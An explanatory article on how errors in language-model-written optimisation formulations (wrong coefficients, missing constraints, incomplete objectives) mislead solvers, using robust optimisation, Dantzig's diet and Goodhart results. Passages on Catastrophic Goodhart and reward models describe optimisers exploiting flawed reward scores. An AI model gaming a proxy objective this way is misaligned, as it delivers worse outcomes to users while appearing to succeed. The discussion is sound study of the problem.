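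The chance of failure can exceed one half when the solver has alternatives to choose from, for the same reason that it tends to select overestimated options. Suppose two cakes sell for the same price and each takes two hours to make, but the language model is equally likely to write 1.9 or 2.1 hours for each, independently. In 75% of cases, at least one cake is listed at 1.9 hours and the solver selects it. If the plan uses all the staff time, it fails in those cases because the cake takes longer than listed.

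The cost of a failure depends on how the user responds to it. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives the example of a company that makes a drug by extracting an active agent from either of two raw materials. The first costs $100 a kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the agent. The second costs $199.90 a kilogram and contains 0.02 grams, which makes it slightly cheaper per gram of agent. The solver's plan is therefore to spend the whole $100,000 budget and buy only the second material, for a predicted profit of $8,820.

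Now suppose the agent content of the second material is equally likely to be 2% above or 2% below the stated figure. When it is below, the company can't make the planned number of packs. If it makes 2% fewer, its profit falls to about $6,900, more than a fifth below the forecast, because it has already paid for the raw material and its margin was thin. When the content is above, the company gains nothing, because it still makes only the planned number of packs. The average profit is therefore about 11% below the forecast, even though the stated content is right on average.

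In the bad case, most of this disappointment is also decision loss. If the first material's label is accurate, buying it would have earned about $8,770, so the wrong choice costs the company more than $1,800.

### Large quantities that nearly cancel

The violations in these examples are small compared with the limits, but they can be much larger when a constraint compares two big totals that nearly cancel. PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, contains such a constraint. It belongs to NETLIB, a public library of solver test problems, many of which come from real applications.

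Constraint 372 of PILOT4 requires a sum of terms to be at least 23.387. Most of its coefficients are numbers like 8.598819, which probably describe technical processes that nobody can measure to seven digits. One coefficient is 1, which Ben-Tal and colleagues treat as exact because it probably reflects the structure of the problem. The table shows the coefficients they print, each multiplied by the corresponding value in the solver's plan.

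| Part of constraint 372 | Contribution to the sum | Largest change from 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Term with the exact coefficient | +104,958.3 | 0 |
| Largest uncertain term | −53,660.8 | 53.7 |
| Second largest | −24,404.4 | 24.4 |
| Third largest | −10,405.4 | 10.4 |
| Four other uncertain terms | −16,464.3 | 16.5 |
| Total | 23.4 | 104.9 |

The plan meets the constraint exactly, but only because about 104,935 units on one side almost cancel 104,958 on the other. If every uncertain coefficient is wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the sum falls by 104.9, which violates the constraint by about 450% of its right-hand side. The violation is this large because, as with the trader's price error, even a small fraction of the totals is large compared with the difference between them.

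The errors are unlikely to all point in the harmful direction, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%. The plan broke the constraint in half of the sets, and in 18% of the sets it did so by more than 150% of the right-hand side. They report a mean violation of 125%, which fits an average over only the sets that broke the constraint. If the other sets were counted as zero, the mean would be about 63%. *Robust optimization*, an earlier survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), gives the same worst case of 450% for errors of 0.01%, but this must be a slip, because errors that small can change the sum by at most 10.5.

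These percentages can make the failure look worse than it is. A shortfall of 105 units is 450% of 23, but only 0.1% of the quantities being balanced. Raising the positive term by 0.1% once the true coefficients were known would be a minor repair, but that term's variable may also appear in other constraints that have no slack. Ben-Tal and colleagues warn that there is generally no obvious way to repair such a plan with a small change, and that some plans have to be completely reshaped.

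### How common such failures are

The PILOT4 example comes from *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), in which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB. They solved each one with CPLEX, a commercial solver, and then checked whether its plan still met the constraints after small random changes to the coefficients.

They had to decide which coefficients might be inaccurate without knowing what most of the numbers meant. They treated every coefficient in an equation as exact. In the other constraints, they treated fractions with a denominator of at most 100 as exact and all other coefficients as uncertain. Treating the equations as exact favoured the optimal plans, because almost any error in an equation's coefficients would make a plan violate it.

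With errors of 0.01%, the plans for 13 of the 90 problems violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in six of those problems, and the largest was 210,000%, in PILOT4.

That last figure must come from a constraint other than 372, because errors of 0.01% can violate constraint 372 by at most 45%. The book's preface doesn't identify which of PILOT4's 410 constraints it is. For errors of 0.01% to produce a violation 2,100 times the right-hand side, the absolute values of the uncertain terms in that constraint must add up to at least 21 million times the right-hand side, so the cancellation is far more extreme than in constraint 372.

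The other 77 problems had no violation above 50%, but they may have had smaller ones that would matter in practice. The share of fragile problems may also differ elsewhere. In *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library*, Keil and Jansson cite a finding that 71% of the NETLIB problems are ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the data can have very large effects. The short textbook problems in many tests of language models rarely contain such large cancelling totals. Plans for real factories or power networks are more likely to contain them, because they track large flows of materials or energy that must balance.

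### Requiring the plan to work across a range

*Robust optimisation* handles uncertain coefficients by requiring a plan to stay feasible for every value in a stated range. The resulting problem is called the *robust counterpart* of the original. If the objective is uncertain too, the counterpart uses each plan's worst objective value over the range.

Suppose the baker thinks that bread and cakes could each take up to 5% more staff time than the language model wrote. The counterpart has to satisfy infinitely many versions of the staff constraint, one for each pair of possible times. But a batch can't use a negative amount of time, so the hardest version is the one where both products take as long as possible. A plan that satisfies

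1.05*b* + 2.1*c* ≤ 16

satisfies all the others as well.

The same reasoning works for any linear constraint *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *L*. If each coefficient *a*ᵢ may be wrong by up to *d*ᵢ in either direction, the worst case adds *d*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ| for each variable, and the counterpart is

*a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ + *d*₁|*x*₁| + … + *d*ₙ|*x*ₙ| ≤ *L*.

The absolute values are needed because some variables may be negative. A standard technique replaces each |*x*ᵢ| with a new variable *y*ᵢ that must be at least *x*ᵢ and at least −*x*ᵢ. The counterpart is then still a linear program, which ordinary solvers can handle. A. L. Soyster studied problems of this kind in 1973.

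The formula also explains how the counterpart avoids plans like the one for PILOT4. The two large totals in constraint 372 cancel, but the safety margins for their errors add up. A plan with large cancelling quantities therefore needs a large margin, which pushes the solver towards plans with smaller quantities.

Guarding against the worst value of every coefficient at once can be too cautious. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a limit, usually called Γ, on how many coefficients in a constraint differ from their written values. The plan must stay feasible whichever Γ coefficients take their worst values. For the baker, Γ = 1 means that either bread or cakes may take 5% longer, but not both.

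| Coefficients that may deviate (Γ) | Bread | Cakes | Profit | Staff hours if both products take 5% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | £520 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 4.55 | 5.45 | £509 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 4.76 | 5.24 | £505 | 16.0 |

With Γ = 1, the plan is safe if cakes alone take longer, and it exceeds the available time by only about a quarter of an hour if both do. When a constraint has dozens of uncertain coefficients, setting Γ well below their number can save much more, because independent errors are rarely all in the same direction.

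### What the safety margin costs

Guarding against both errors reduces the baker's profit by £15 a day, about 3%, even on days when the written times are right. This reduction in the objective's value is called the price of robustness.

When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required plans for the NETLIB problems to withstand errors of 0.1%, ten times the errors in their test, no problem lost more than 1% of its objective value. They found this surprising. The loss was probably small because such problems have many nearly optimal plans, only some of which depend on exact cancellation.

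Robustness costs the drug company more. The robust counterpart of its problem allows for errors of up to 0.5% in the first material and 2% in the second. In the worst case, a gram of the agent then costs about $10,050 from the first material and $10,200 from the second, so the solver switches entirely to the first. The predicted profit falls by just under 6%, from $8,820 to $8,295, but the company can count on that profit as long as both materials stay within their ranges.

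The damage can be much greater. In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 concentric rings. The solver chose a weight for each ring so that the antenna would respond strongly to signals from almost directly overhead and as weakly as possible to signals from low angles. With exact weights, the strongest unwanted response was 0.018, compared with a wanted response of 0.9 to 1. But engineers can't set the weights exactly, and an error in a weight has the same effect as an error in the coefficients it multiplies. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the strongest unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536. The design evidently relied on enormous contributions from the rings cancelling almost perfectly.

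A design that allowed for the worst combination of errors had an unwanted response of 0.110. A less cautious design, based on what independent random errors typically add up to, achieved 0.065 and stayed within 0.001 of that in simulations of the 0.1% errors. On the original objective, 0.065 is more than three times worse than the optimal design's 0.018. But the optimal design would not work as an antenna, so its score is a poor baseline for judging how much performance the robust designs give up.

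The loss from making a plan robust also depends on when the user must commit to it. The basic robust counterpart assumes that the user fixes every decision before learning the true data. Suppose two market stalls will sell at most 100 loaves between them, but nobody knows how many each will sell. A baker who must stock both stalls in advance and never run out needs 100 loaves at each. If the baker can see where the customers go before sending the bread, 100 loaves are enough. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe extensions of the method for decisions that can wait.

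### Errors outside the range

A robust counterpart protects only against errors within the range someone has specified. If the language model writes one hour of work for a batch of cakes instead of two, a margin of 5% covers times up to 63 minutes, and the plan still fails badly. Asking the model to supply the range may not help, because the same misreading can produce a range that excludes the true value.

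The NETLIB study's rule for choosing uncertain coefficients would also work poorly on numbers supplied by a language model. The rule treats simple numbers as exact, which is reasonable when an engineer has written a 1 to mean exactly one unit. But language models often guess in round numbers, so the rule would exempt many of the figures that most need a margin. A pipeline could record where each number came from and set wider ranges for the guesses.

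The method also takes the list of constraints as given. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that the structure of the problem is known and only its data are uncertain, so the method can't protect against a constraint that the language model left out, which has no coefficients to vary. Suppose the model omits the baker's staff limit, and the baker allows for oven times up to 5% longer than stated. The robust plan falls from ten batches of cakes to about nine and a half, which still need 19 hours of staff time when only 16 are available.

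## What does a solver do when a constraint is left out?

If the baker's staff limit is left out, the solver can still choose any workable plan, but it can also choose plans that need more staff time than the baker has, such as ten batches of cakes. The profit it calculates will therefore stay the same or rise.

Suppose the objective is right but one constraint is missing. The solver can then also choose plans that break that constraint. If any of them scores higher than the best workable plan, the solver will always return an unworkable plan. If the solver's plan satisfies the missing constraint, it is also the best plan for the full problem, because it scored at least as well as every workable plan.

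The next table uses the original bakery, with an extra rule that the baker can sell at most eight batches of bread a day.

| Missing limit | Solver's plan (bread, cakes) | Promised profit | Result in the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread sales | 4, 6 | £520 | The plan is right |
| Staff hours | 0, 10 | £600 | Needs 20 staff hours; the baker has 16 |
| Oven hours | 8, 4 | £560 | Needs 12 oven hours; the baker has 10 |
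| Staff and oven hours | None | No maximum | The solver reports "unbounded" |

The baker's loss depends on when the baker notices the missing staff limit, so the plan's predicted earnings aren't enough to work it out. Without the limit, those predicted earnings are £80 higher than the best workable plan's. If the baker follows the plan until the staff time runs out, eight batches of cakes earn £480, which is £40 less than the best workable plan (the decision loss) and £120 less than predicted (the disappointment). If the baker notices early enough to switch to the best workable plan, the decision loss is zero.

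The missing sales limit did no harm because it was inactive, meaning that the best plan sold less than the limit allowed. In a linear program, deleting a constraint that has slack at the best plan never allows a better plan. If it did, a short step from the best plan towards the better one would raise the profit while still satisfying every original constraint, which is impossible because the best plan has the highest profit those constraints allow.

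This argument fails for integer programs, where short steps may not be allowed. Suppose batches must be whole and the baker has icing for five and a half batches of cakes. The best plan is five batches of each product, worth £500, with some icing left over. Deleting the icing limit still changes the best plan to four batches of bread and six of cakes.

### When the plan can improve for ever

A linear program is unbounded when its objective can be improved for ever without breaking a constraint. Suppose the program maximises *p*·*x*, where *x* is the plan and *p* is the list of the objective's coefficients, and every constraint has the form *a*·*x* ≤ *L*. If a feasible plan exists, the program is unbounded when some change *d* to the plan satisfies *p*·*d* > 0, and *a*·*d* ≤ 0 for every constraint. Adding *d* to the plan then improves the objective without using up any limit, so it can be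 repeated any number of times.

If the bakery problem has neither an oven limit nor a staff limit, adding batches of cakes is an unbounded direction. Restoring either limit blocks it, because each batch uses both oven and staff time. A missing constraint therefore makes a problem unbounded only if no other constraint blocks the same direction.

The direction in which the objective improves without limit may involve several variables. *Debugging infeasibility*, part of the manual for the commercial solver MOSEK, contains a problem with seven variables in which changing any one variable alone cannot improve the objective without limit. But lowering two variables and raising two others by the same amount loses 1,200 and gains 1,300 at each step, for a net gain of 100, and the steps can be repeated forever. MOSEK suggests putting a lower limit on one of the falling variables, which blocks this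 direction.

A missing constraint can expose another mistake. Suppose the language model extracts bread's profit as £25 instead of £40 and also leaves out the rule that batches can't be negative. Baking two fewer batches of bread frees two staff hours for one more batch of cakes, which appears to lose £50 and gain £60. Nothing stops the solver from repeating this exchange after bread reaches zero, so it reports that the problem is unbounded. When the rule was present, the solver gave no warning, and the same wrong profit led to a plan of eight batches of cakes that cost the baker £40 a day.

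An "unbounded" message can warn of an error in the formulation. FICO's *Unboundedness*, from its solver manual, lists missing constraints and wrong signs as typical causes, and adds that the message can also appear when the solver minimises a problem it should maximise. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024), which describes a system of language model agents that write and debug formulations, also notes that the message may mean a constraint is missing.

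A solver's message that a problem is unbounded doesn't identify the missing constraint. GAMS's *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020) recommends adding very large limits to the variables, solving again and looking for excessively large values, because the variables that the solver marks aren't always the ones that need a limit. LINDO has a tool that can find a variable whose limit would bound the whole problem. But a limit that makes the problem solvable may be unrelated to the constraint the user forgot. If a language model responds to the message by adding an arbitrary limit, it hides the error without restoring the missing constraint.

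The message can also be misleading. According to *Approaching a Linear Program Correctly*, a discussion on the Julia programming language forum, some solvers report it when they have found an improving direction, even if they haven't found a feasible plan. Blocking that direction may then reveal that the constraints contradict each other.

A loose limit can suppress the warning, as the trader's cap on purchases did. Suppose the oven and staff limits are missing, but the formulation caps each product at 1,000 batches. The solver returns a plan worth £100,000 a day, which no baker would believe. With a cap of 12, it returns 12 batches of each, worth £1,200 a day, which looks much more ordinary even though it needs 24 oven hours and 36 staff hours.

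### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s, a doctor advised George Dantzig, who devised the simplex method for linear programs, to lose weight. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls letting a computer choose his menu. The model included more than 500 foods and limited the diet to under 1,500 calories a day. Because dieters are always hungry, it maximised the feeling of fullness, which Dantzig measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

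The first menu looked odd but possible, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source described vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so all its weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day because the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. He then limited the diet to three cubes, and later described this as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

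The third menu included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, so they added a limit on bran. The fourth menu was almost the same but replaced the bran with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, apparently because the two foods had similar nutritional content. Anne then took over the menu, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar came from a wrong coefficient, while the other three foods came from unstated constraints. But correcting the coefficient might not have removed the vinegar. Vinegar is about 95% water, so the right figure would have cut its score to about a twentieth. Five hundred gallons weigh nearly two tonnes, and a twentieth of that is still about 95 kilograms of "fullness" a day, far more than an ordinary menu could provide. The formulation also needed a limit on how much a person can eat and drink.

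All these gaps were there from the start, but the solver returned only the highest-scoring plan. Each repair ruled out that plan and exposed the next best one, which exploited another gap. The repairs were also narrow. For example, a limit on bouillon cubes doesn't restrict other salty foods, as a limit on salt would. The limit on bran failed for the same reason, and the solver replaced the bran with molasses.

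### Why people leave limits unsaid

When Dantzig asked why the requirements didn't limit salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. People usually state the limits they expect somebody to reach. Nutritional advice can omit a salt limit that would rule out 200 bouillon cubes, because hardly anyone would consider eating that many. But a solver compares all the plans the formulation allows, including those no person would propose.

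Some unstated rules apply to almost every problem of a certain kind. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues mention that a vehicle can't have a negative capacity and that the number of employees must be a whole number. In their factory example, the description omits the rule that production can't be negative, and their system adds it. A language model has a fair chance of supplying such rules from general knowledge.

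Limits particular to one user are harder to supply, and even the user may not know them. A baker who has never made more than seven batches of cakes at a time may not know that the fridge holds only seven. Established routines often stay within limits that nobody has written down, and a solver's plan may be the first to depart from those routines.

### Objectives that omit something the user values

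A formulation can also omit something from the objective. Dantzig's formulation gave no value to health, so within the stated requirements, any gain in bulk could outweigh any harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions. It describes the world by a list *s* of attributes, and the user wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* is a function that rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The optimiser's objective rewards only some of the attributes.

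If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective rewards.

This isn't always harmful, because the lowest level may be acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions:

- For every number *u*, the states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 that are truly worth at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. This condition ignores the lowest levels.
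- The lowest level of some omitted attribute is low enough.

The true value then eventually falls below *u*, however low *u* is. The first condition can hold when each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value than the last.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the role of the lowest level with two attributes, such as happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Their true value is *x* + *y*, but the objective rewards only *x*. Under the resource limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the state with the highest true value has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Neth sets the lowest level at zero, and the other rows of the table extend the example.

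| Lowest level of *y* | Final level of *x* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first and last rows, *x* rises by less than 0.08 while the true value falls by about 100. The optimiser increases *x* despite this loss because *y* has no effect on its objective.

In most ordinary planning problems, the lowest levels are much less extreme. Suppose the language model leaves bread's profit out of the original bakery's objective, so only cakes count. The oven and staff limits satisfy the resource assumption, because making more of either product uses more of both. As the theorem predicts, bread falls to its lowest level, zero, and the solver chooses eight batches of cakes. This costs the baker £40 a day. The loss can't grow without limit, because the baker can't make a negative amount of bread. Unlimited loss is more relevant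 to things that can keep getting worse for a long time, such as debt or a repair backlog.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, under which the optimiser eventually leaves the user worse off than at the start. Some omitted attribute must currently be above its lowest level, and every state where it is at that level must be worth less than the current state. If the baker now makes five batches of each product, the current profit of £500 is more than any plan without bread can earn, so the solver's plan loses money. If the baker now makes six batches of bread and three of cakes, the current profit is only £420, and the same wrong plan would raise it by £60.

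A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) pointed out that much of the paper's result follows from assuming that value and resource use rise with every attribute. That assumption doesn't always fit, because in many planning problems an omitted attribute improves along with the objective. For example, shorter delivery routes usually reduce both costs and emissions, so an objective that leaves out emissions may still lead to a good plan.

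An objective can lead to a bad plan even if it includes every attribute the user values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that reward all these attributes but trade them off wrongly. Such an objective leads to a plan on the *Pareto frontier*, where the user can't have more of one attribute without accepting less of another. Cross et al. prove that when the feasible set is bounded, some objective of this kind leads to the worst plan on the frontier.

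In the bakery, the worst plan on the frontier is ten batches of bread, which earns £400. Overvaluing bread at £65 led to this plan and cost the baker £120, three times as much as leaving bread out of the objective. The proof shows only that such objectives exist, not how often a language model would write one.

### Remedies for an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted attributes at their present levels. If the objective values the other attributes correctly at those levels, any gain in the objective is a real gain. The baker could keep bread at its current amount and let the solver change only the cakes. But somebody has to know which attributes to protect, and those are the ones missing from the list. Holding them fixed can also be undesirable. Another NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree, which the optimiser would have to keep cutting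 to the same height.

Another suggested remedy is for the user to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. If the optimiser moves slowly enough and wastes no resources, the true value rises until the most valuable attributes are equally worth pursuing. Combining both remedies eventually leads to the best state, provided that returns don't increase and the feasible set is convex.

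Neth and a NeurIPS reviewer object that users can't choose the right attributes unless they already know the true objective, in which case they could give it to the optimiser directly. Dantzig's daily repairs were an informal version of this remedy and didn't require a complete list of what makes a diet healthy. The repairs worked because Dantzig could reject a menu before eating it, whereas the optimiser in the theorem changes the world as it runs.

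### Missing constraints or wrong estimates?

Grauer's *Extreme mean-variance solutions* similarly argues that many optimised portfolios have extreme holdings mainly because the budget is the only constraint in the formulation, and less because of errors in the estimated returns. A fuller formulation would include realistic constraints, use other variables to predict returns and specify the investor's tolerance for risk.

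According to Grauer, investors who do none of these things miss very profitable opportunities. That finding supports the fuller formulation as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the constraints alone contribute.

In the earlier example of two nearly identical assets, the large loss required both wrong return estimates and permission to sell short, so correcting either would have prevented most of it. The constraint is often easier to get right, because investors can check whether they may sell short but can't know next year's returns.

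A constraint can help even when it is wrong. Jagannathan and Ma (2002) argue in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* that limits on holdings can reduce risk even if the truly best portfolio would break them. The limits exclude some good portfolios, but they restrict how far errors in the estimates can move the solution.

### What default limits do and cost

A pipeline can apply this idea by giving every variable a default upper limit unless the user states another. The table shows the results for the original bakery when the formulation caps each product at the same number of batches.

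| Cap on each product | Plan without the staff limit (bread, cakes) | Staff hours needed | Plan with the staff limit | True profit with the staff limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 10 | 20 | 4, 6 | £520 |
| 8 | 2, 8 | 18 | 4, 6 | £520 |
| 6 | 4, 6 | 16 | 4, 6 | £520 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 15 | 5, 5 | £500 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 12 | 4, 4 | £400 |

A cap of eight reduces the damage from the missing staff limit, and a cap of six happens to remove it. But a cap of five costs £20 a day and a cap of four costs £120, even when every real constraint is present. The baker would have trouble detecting that loss because the plan is workable and earns exactly what the solver calculated.

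Default lower limits carry the same risk. In Gurobi, a variable can't fall below zero unless the formulation gives it a negative lower bound. This suits a variable that counts batches of bread, but it silently rules out short sales or temperatures below freezing.

Limits based on facts, such as the size of the oven or last year's highest sales, are less arbitrary than a single number for every variable. A pipeline should also record which limits are defaults. If the solver's plan reaches one of them, a number the user never gave may be determining the plan, and the pipeline can prompt the user for the real limit. In a linear program, a default limit that the plan doesn't reach hasn't reduced the predicted profit.

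## When does a stronger solver make a wrong objective more costly?

A stronger solver, meaning one that reaches a better value of the extracted objective, increases the loss from some extraction errors and reduces it from others. It can increase the loss by finding plans that the wrong objective overrates. A weak solver misses many of these plans because its search ends before it finds them, and limits on the variables rule out some of them for any solver.

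A solver's strength matters when a problem is too large or too awkward to solve exactly, because different solvers then stop at different plans. In a problem as small as the bakery's, every exact solver finds an optimal plan, and a stronger solver only finds one sooner.

### Why the guarantee improves

If no feasible plan's extracted value is off by more than ε, an exact solver's plan loses at most 2ε. A plan with an optimality gap of at most η can also score up to η below the true best plan on the extracted objective, so the limit becomes

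loss ≤ 2ε + η.

The language model's mistake determines ε, so a stronger solver reduces only η. This lowers the upper bound on the loss, at best to 2ε.

The loss can still rise. Suppose the language model writes the profit on a batch of bread in the original bakery as £25 instead of £40, and a solver improves its plan by moving from one corner to the next. The extracted objective understates each plan's profit by £15 per batch of bread, or between £0 and £150 in total. Adding £75 to every extracted value doesn't change the solver's choice and leaves no error larger than £75, so 2ε is £150.

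| Plan (bread, cakes) | Extracted profit | Gap (η) | Limit on the loss (2ε + η) | True profit | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | £0 | £480 | £630 | £0 | £520 |
| 10, 0 | £250 | £230 | £380 | £400 | £120 |
| 4, 6 | £460 | £20 | £170 | £520 | £0 |
| 0, 8 | £480 | £0 | £150 | £480 | £40 |

The limit falls with every move, but the last move costs the baker £40. A solver that stopped one corner earlier would have found the best plan.

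If a new plan beats an old one by more than 2ε on the extracted objective, it must also be better on the true one, because the errors can't account for the whole difference. The first two moves gain £250 and £210, both more than £150, so they must be real improvements. The last gains only £20, which could easily be due to error.

### Choosing the best-looking of *n* options

The limit covers the worst case. A simple model of the average case treats search as choosing one of *n* options. Each option has a true value and an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The solver can measure only their sum, so it picks the option with the largest sum.

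The highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54 for *n* = 10 and 3.24 for *n* = 1,000. If each option's apparent value is the sum of a true value and an error, both drawn independently from that distribution, the apparent values have a variance of 2 and the highest of them averages √2 times as much. On average, half of that highest apparent value is true value and half is error, because the two vary equally.

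| Options examined | Promised value | Delivered value | Disappointment | True value of the best option examined | Loss against that option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

A larger search widens the gap between forecast and result, as the optimiser's curse predicts, but it also gives the user a better option. A user who tracked only that gap would wrongly conclude that the larger search had done harm.

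The last column measures loss against the best option examined, which improves as the search grows. Suppose instead that there are always 1,000 plans and a weak solver examines only ten of them. Measured against the best of all 1,000, its loss is 3.24 − 1.09 = 2.15. A strong solver that examines every plan reduces this to 0.95. So in this model, the loss increases when a solver is given more options, but decreases when a stronger solver is used on a fixed problem.

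Searching more options still improves the result when the errors are larger. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 and the true values have a standard deviation of 1, going from 10 options to 1,000 raises the true value of the chosen option from 0.49 to 1.03. Its value under the extracted objective rises much more, from 4.87 to 10.25.

### When a few errors are enormous

These results depend on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare, but extraction errors may not follow it. Suppose a bakery chain is choosing a site for a new shop. The sites' true profits average £500 a week with a standard deviation of £40, and the language model's estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. In addition, one estimate in 1,000 is ten times too high because of a misplaced decimal point.

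| Sites compared | Chance of at least one misplaced decimal point | Average true profit of the chosen site | The same without misplaced decimal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | £543 | £544 |
| 100 | 10% | £564 | £571 |
| 1,000 | 63% | £539 | £592 |
| 3,000 | 95% | £525 | £600 |

A mistaken estimate of about £5,000 beats all the correct ones, but the site behind it is usually ordinary. Comparing more sites helps at first, then does harm because the solver becomes almost certain to find such an estimate. Beyond about 3,000 sites, the average value of the chosen site starts to rise again, because the solver finds several of these mistakes and picks the one that looks best, which still slightly favours good sites.

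That recovery happens only because each mistake multiplies a value by the same factor. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results about errors that have no maximum size. It calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, and *light-tailed* otherwise. In one model, the optimiser accepts only options whose apparent value is above a threshold, and a higher threshold represents stronger optimisation.

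If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted options eventually falls back to the average of all options, so the search does no better than choosing at random. A very high apparent value can come from a high true value, a large error or both, but when the errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error is by far the most likely explanation. If instead the errors' tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

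Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all the others have no error. The errors average zero at every true value. But at high thresholds, nearly all accepted options come from the middle band, where errors can lift them over the threshold, so their average true value levels off as the threshold rises. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because options at the top of the band need a slightly smaller error to be accepted, and this advantage grows with the threshold.

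Kwa and colleagues also examined reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. One model's scores for 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Yet earlier research had found that optimising too hard for a reward model's scores lowered the true quality of the outputs. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true quality.

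The *OptArgus* panel counts errors by type, not by size, so the distribution of error sizes in formulations written by language models is unknown. But wrong units and misplaced decimal points can make a coefficient ten, a hundred or a thousand times too large, so assuming that errors are normally distributed would probably understate the danger.

### Errors that grow away from familiar plans

A stronger solver can do more harm even when the objective's errors aren't random. An extracted objective is often accurate for plans like those the user has already tried and less accurate for unfamiliar ones, and a stronger solver can find plans that are less like the familiar ones.

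Suppose the baker spends all 100 oven hours a week on bread, which earns £10 an hour. The first few trays of cakes earned £14 an hour, so the language model writes £14 for every hour of cakes in the objective. But the baker has to lower the price to sell more, so *c* hours of cakes earn 14*c* − 0.05*c*² pounds. A heuristic improves the plan by moving one hour at a time from bread to cakes, and a stronger version makes more moves before it stops.

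| Hours moved to cakes | Predicted profit | True profit | Decision loss | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £80 | £0 |
| 20 | £1,080 | £1,060 | £20 | £20 |
| 40 | £1,160 | £1,080 | £0 | £80 |
| 80 | £1,320 | £1,000 | £80 | £320 |
| 100 | £1,400 | £900 | £180 | £500 |

The extracted objective points in the right direction at first, so the early moves help. Beyond 40 hours of cakes, each move still adds £4 to the predicted profit but reduces the true profit. The 2ε limit remains correct but becomes almost useless. Among plans with at most 40 hours of cakes, the error varies by £80, so 2ε is £80. Over the whole feasible set, 2ε is £500, half of what the baker earned to begin with.

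### The same search judged by two standards

When more optimisation leads to worse results in an experiment, the cause is uncertain because the search itself may have changed, or the later designs may have been worse for an unrelated reason. Flynn (2026) removed much of this doubt in *Fidelity Regret* by judging one search against two standards.

The study is about genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a living cell perform a logical operation. A designer builds a circuit from parts called gates, whose behaviour scientists have measured individually. A simulator that needs little computation scores each design by how clearly its "on" and "off" outputs differ. The score leaves out how much the gates slow the cell's growth, so it resembles an extracted objective with a missing term.

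For an AND circuit with three yeast gates, Flynn had language models propose designs and chose among them using a score that takes little compute, at five increasing levels of optimisation. Flynn then evaluated the chosen designs with two more detailed calculations, called references. One measured the burden on growth, and the other how well the outputs separate when individual cells vary. Regret here is the decision loss on a scale from 0 for the best design to 1 for the worst.

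| Reference | Regret of the cheap objective's own optimum | Regret of the chosen designs as optimisation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Growth burden | 0.771 | 0.558, 0.575, 0.623, 0.628, 0.674 |
| Separation of outputs | 0 | 0.313, 0.291, 0.248, 0.233, 0.199 |

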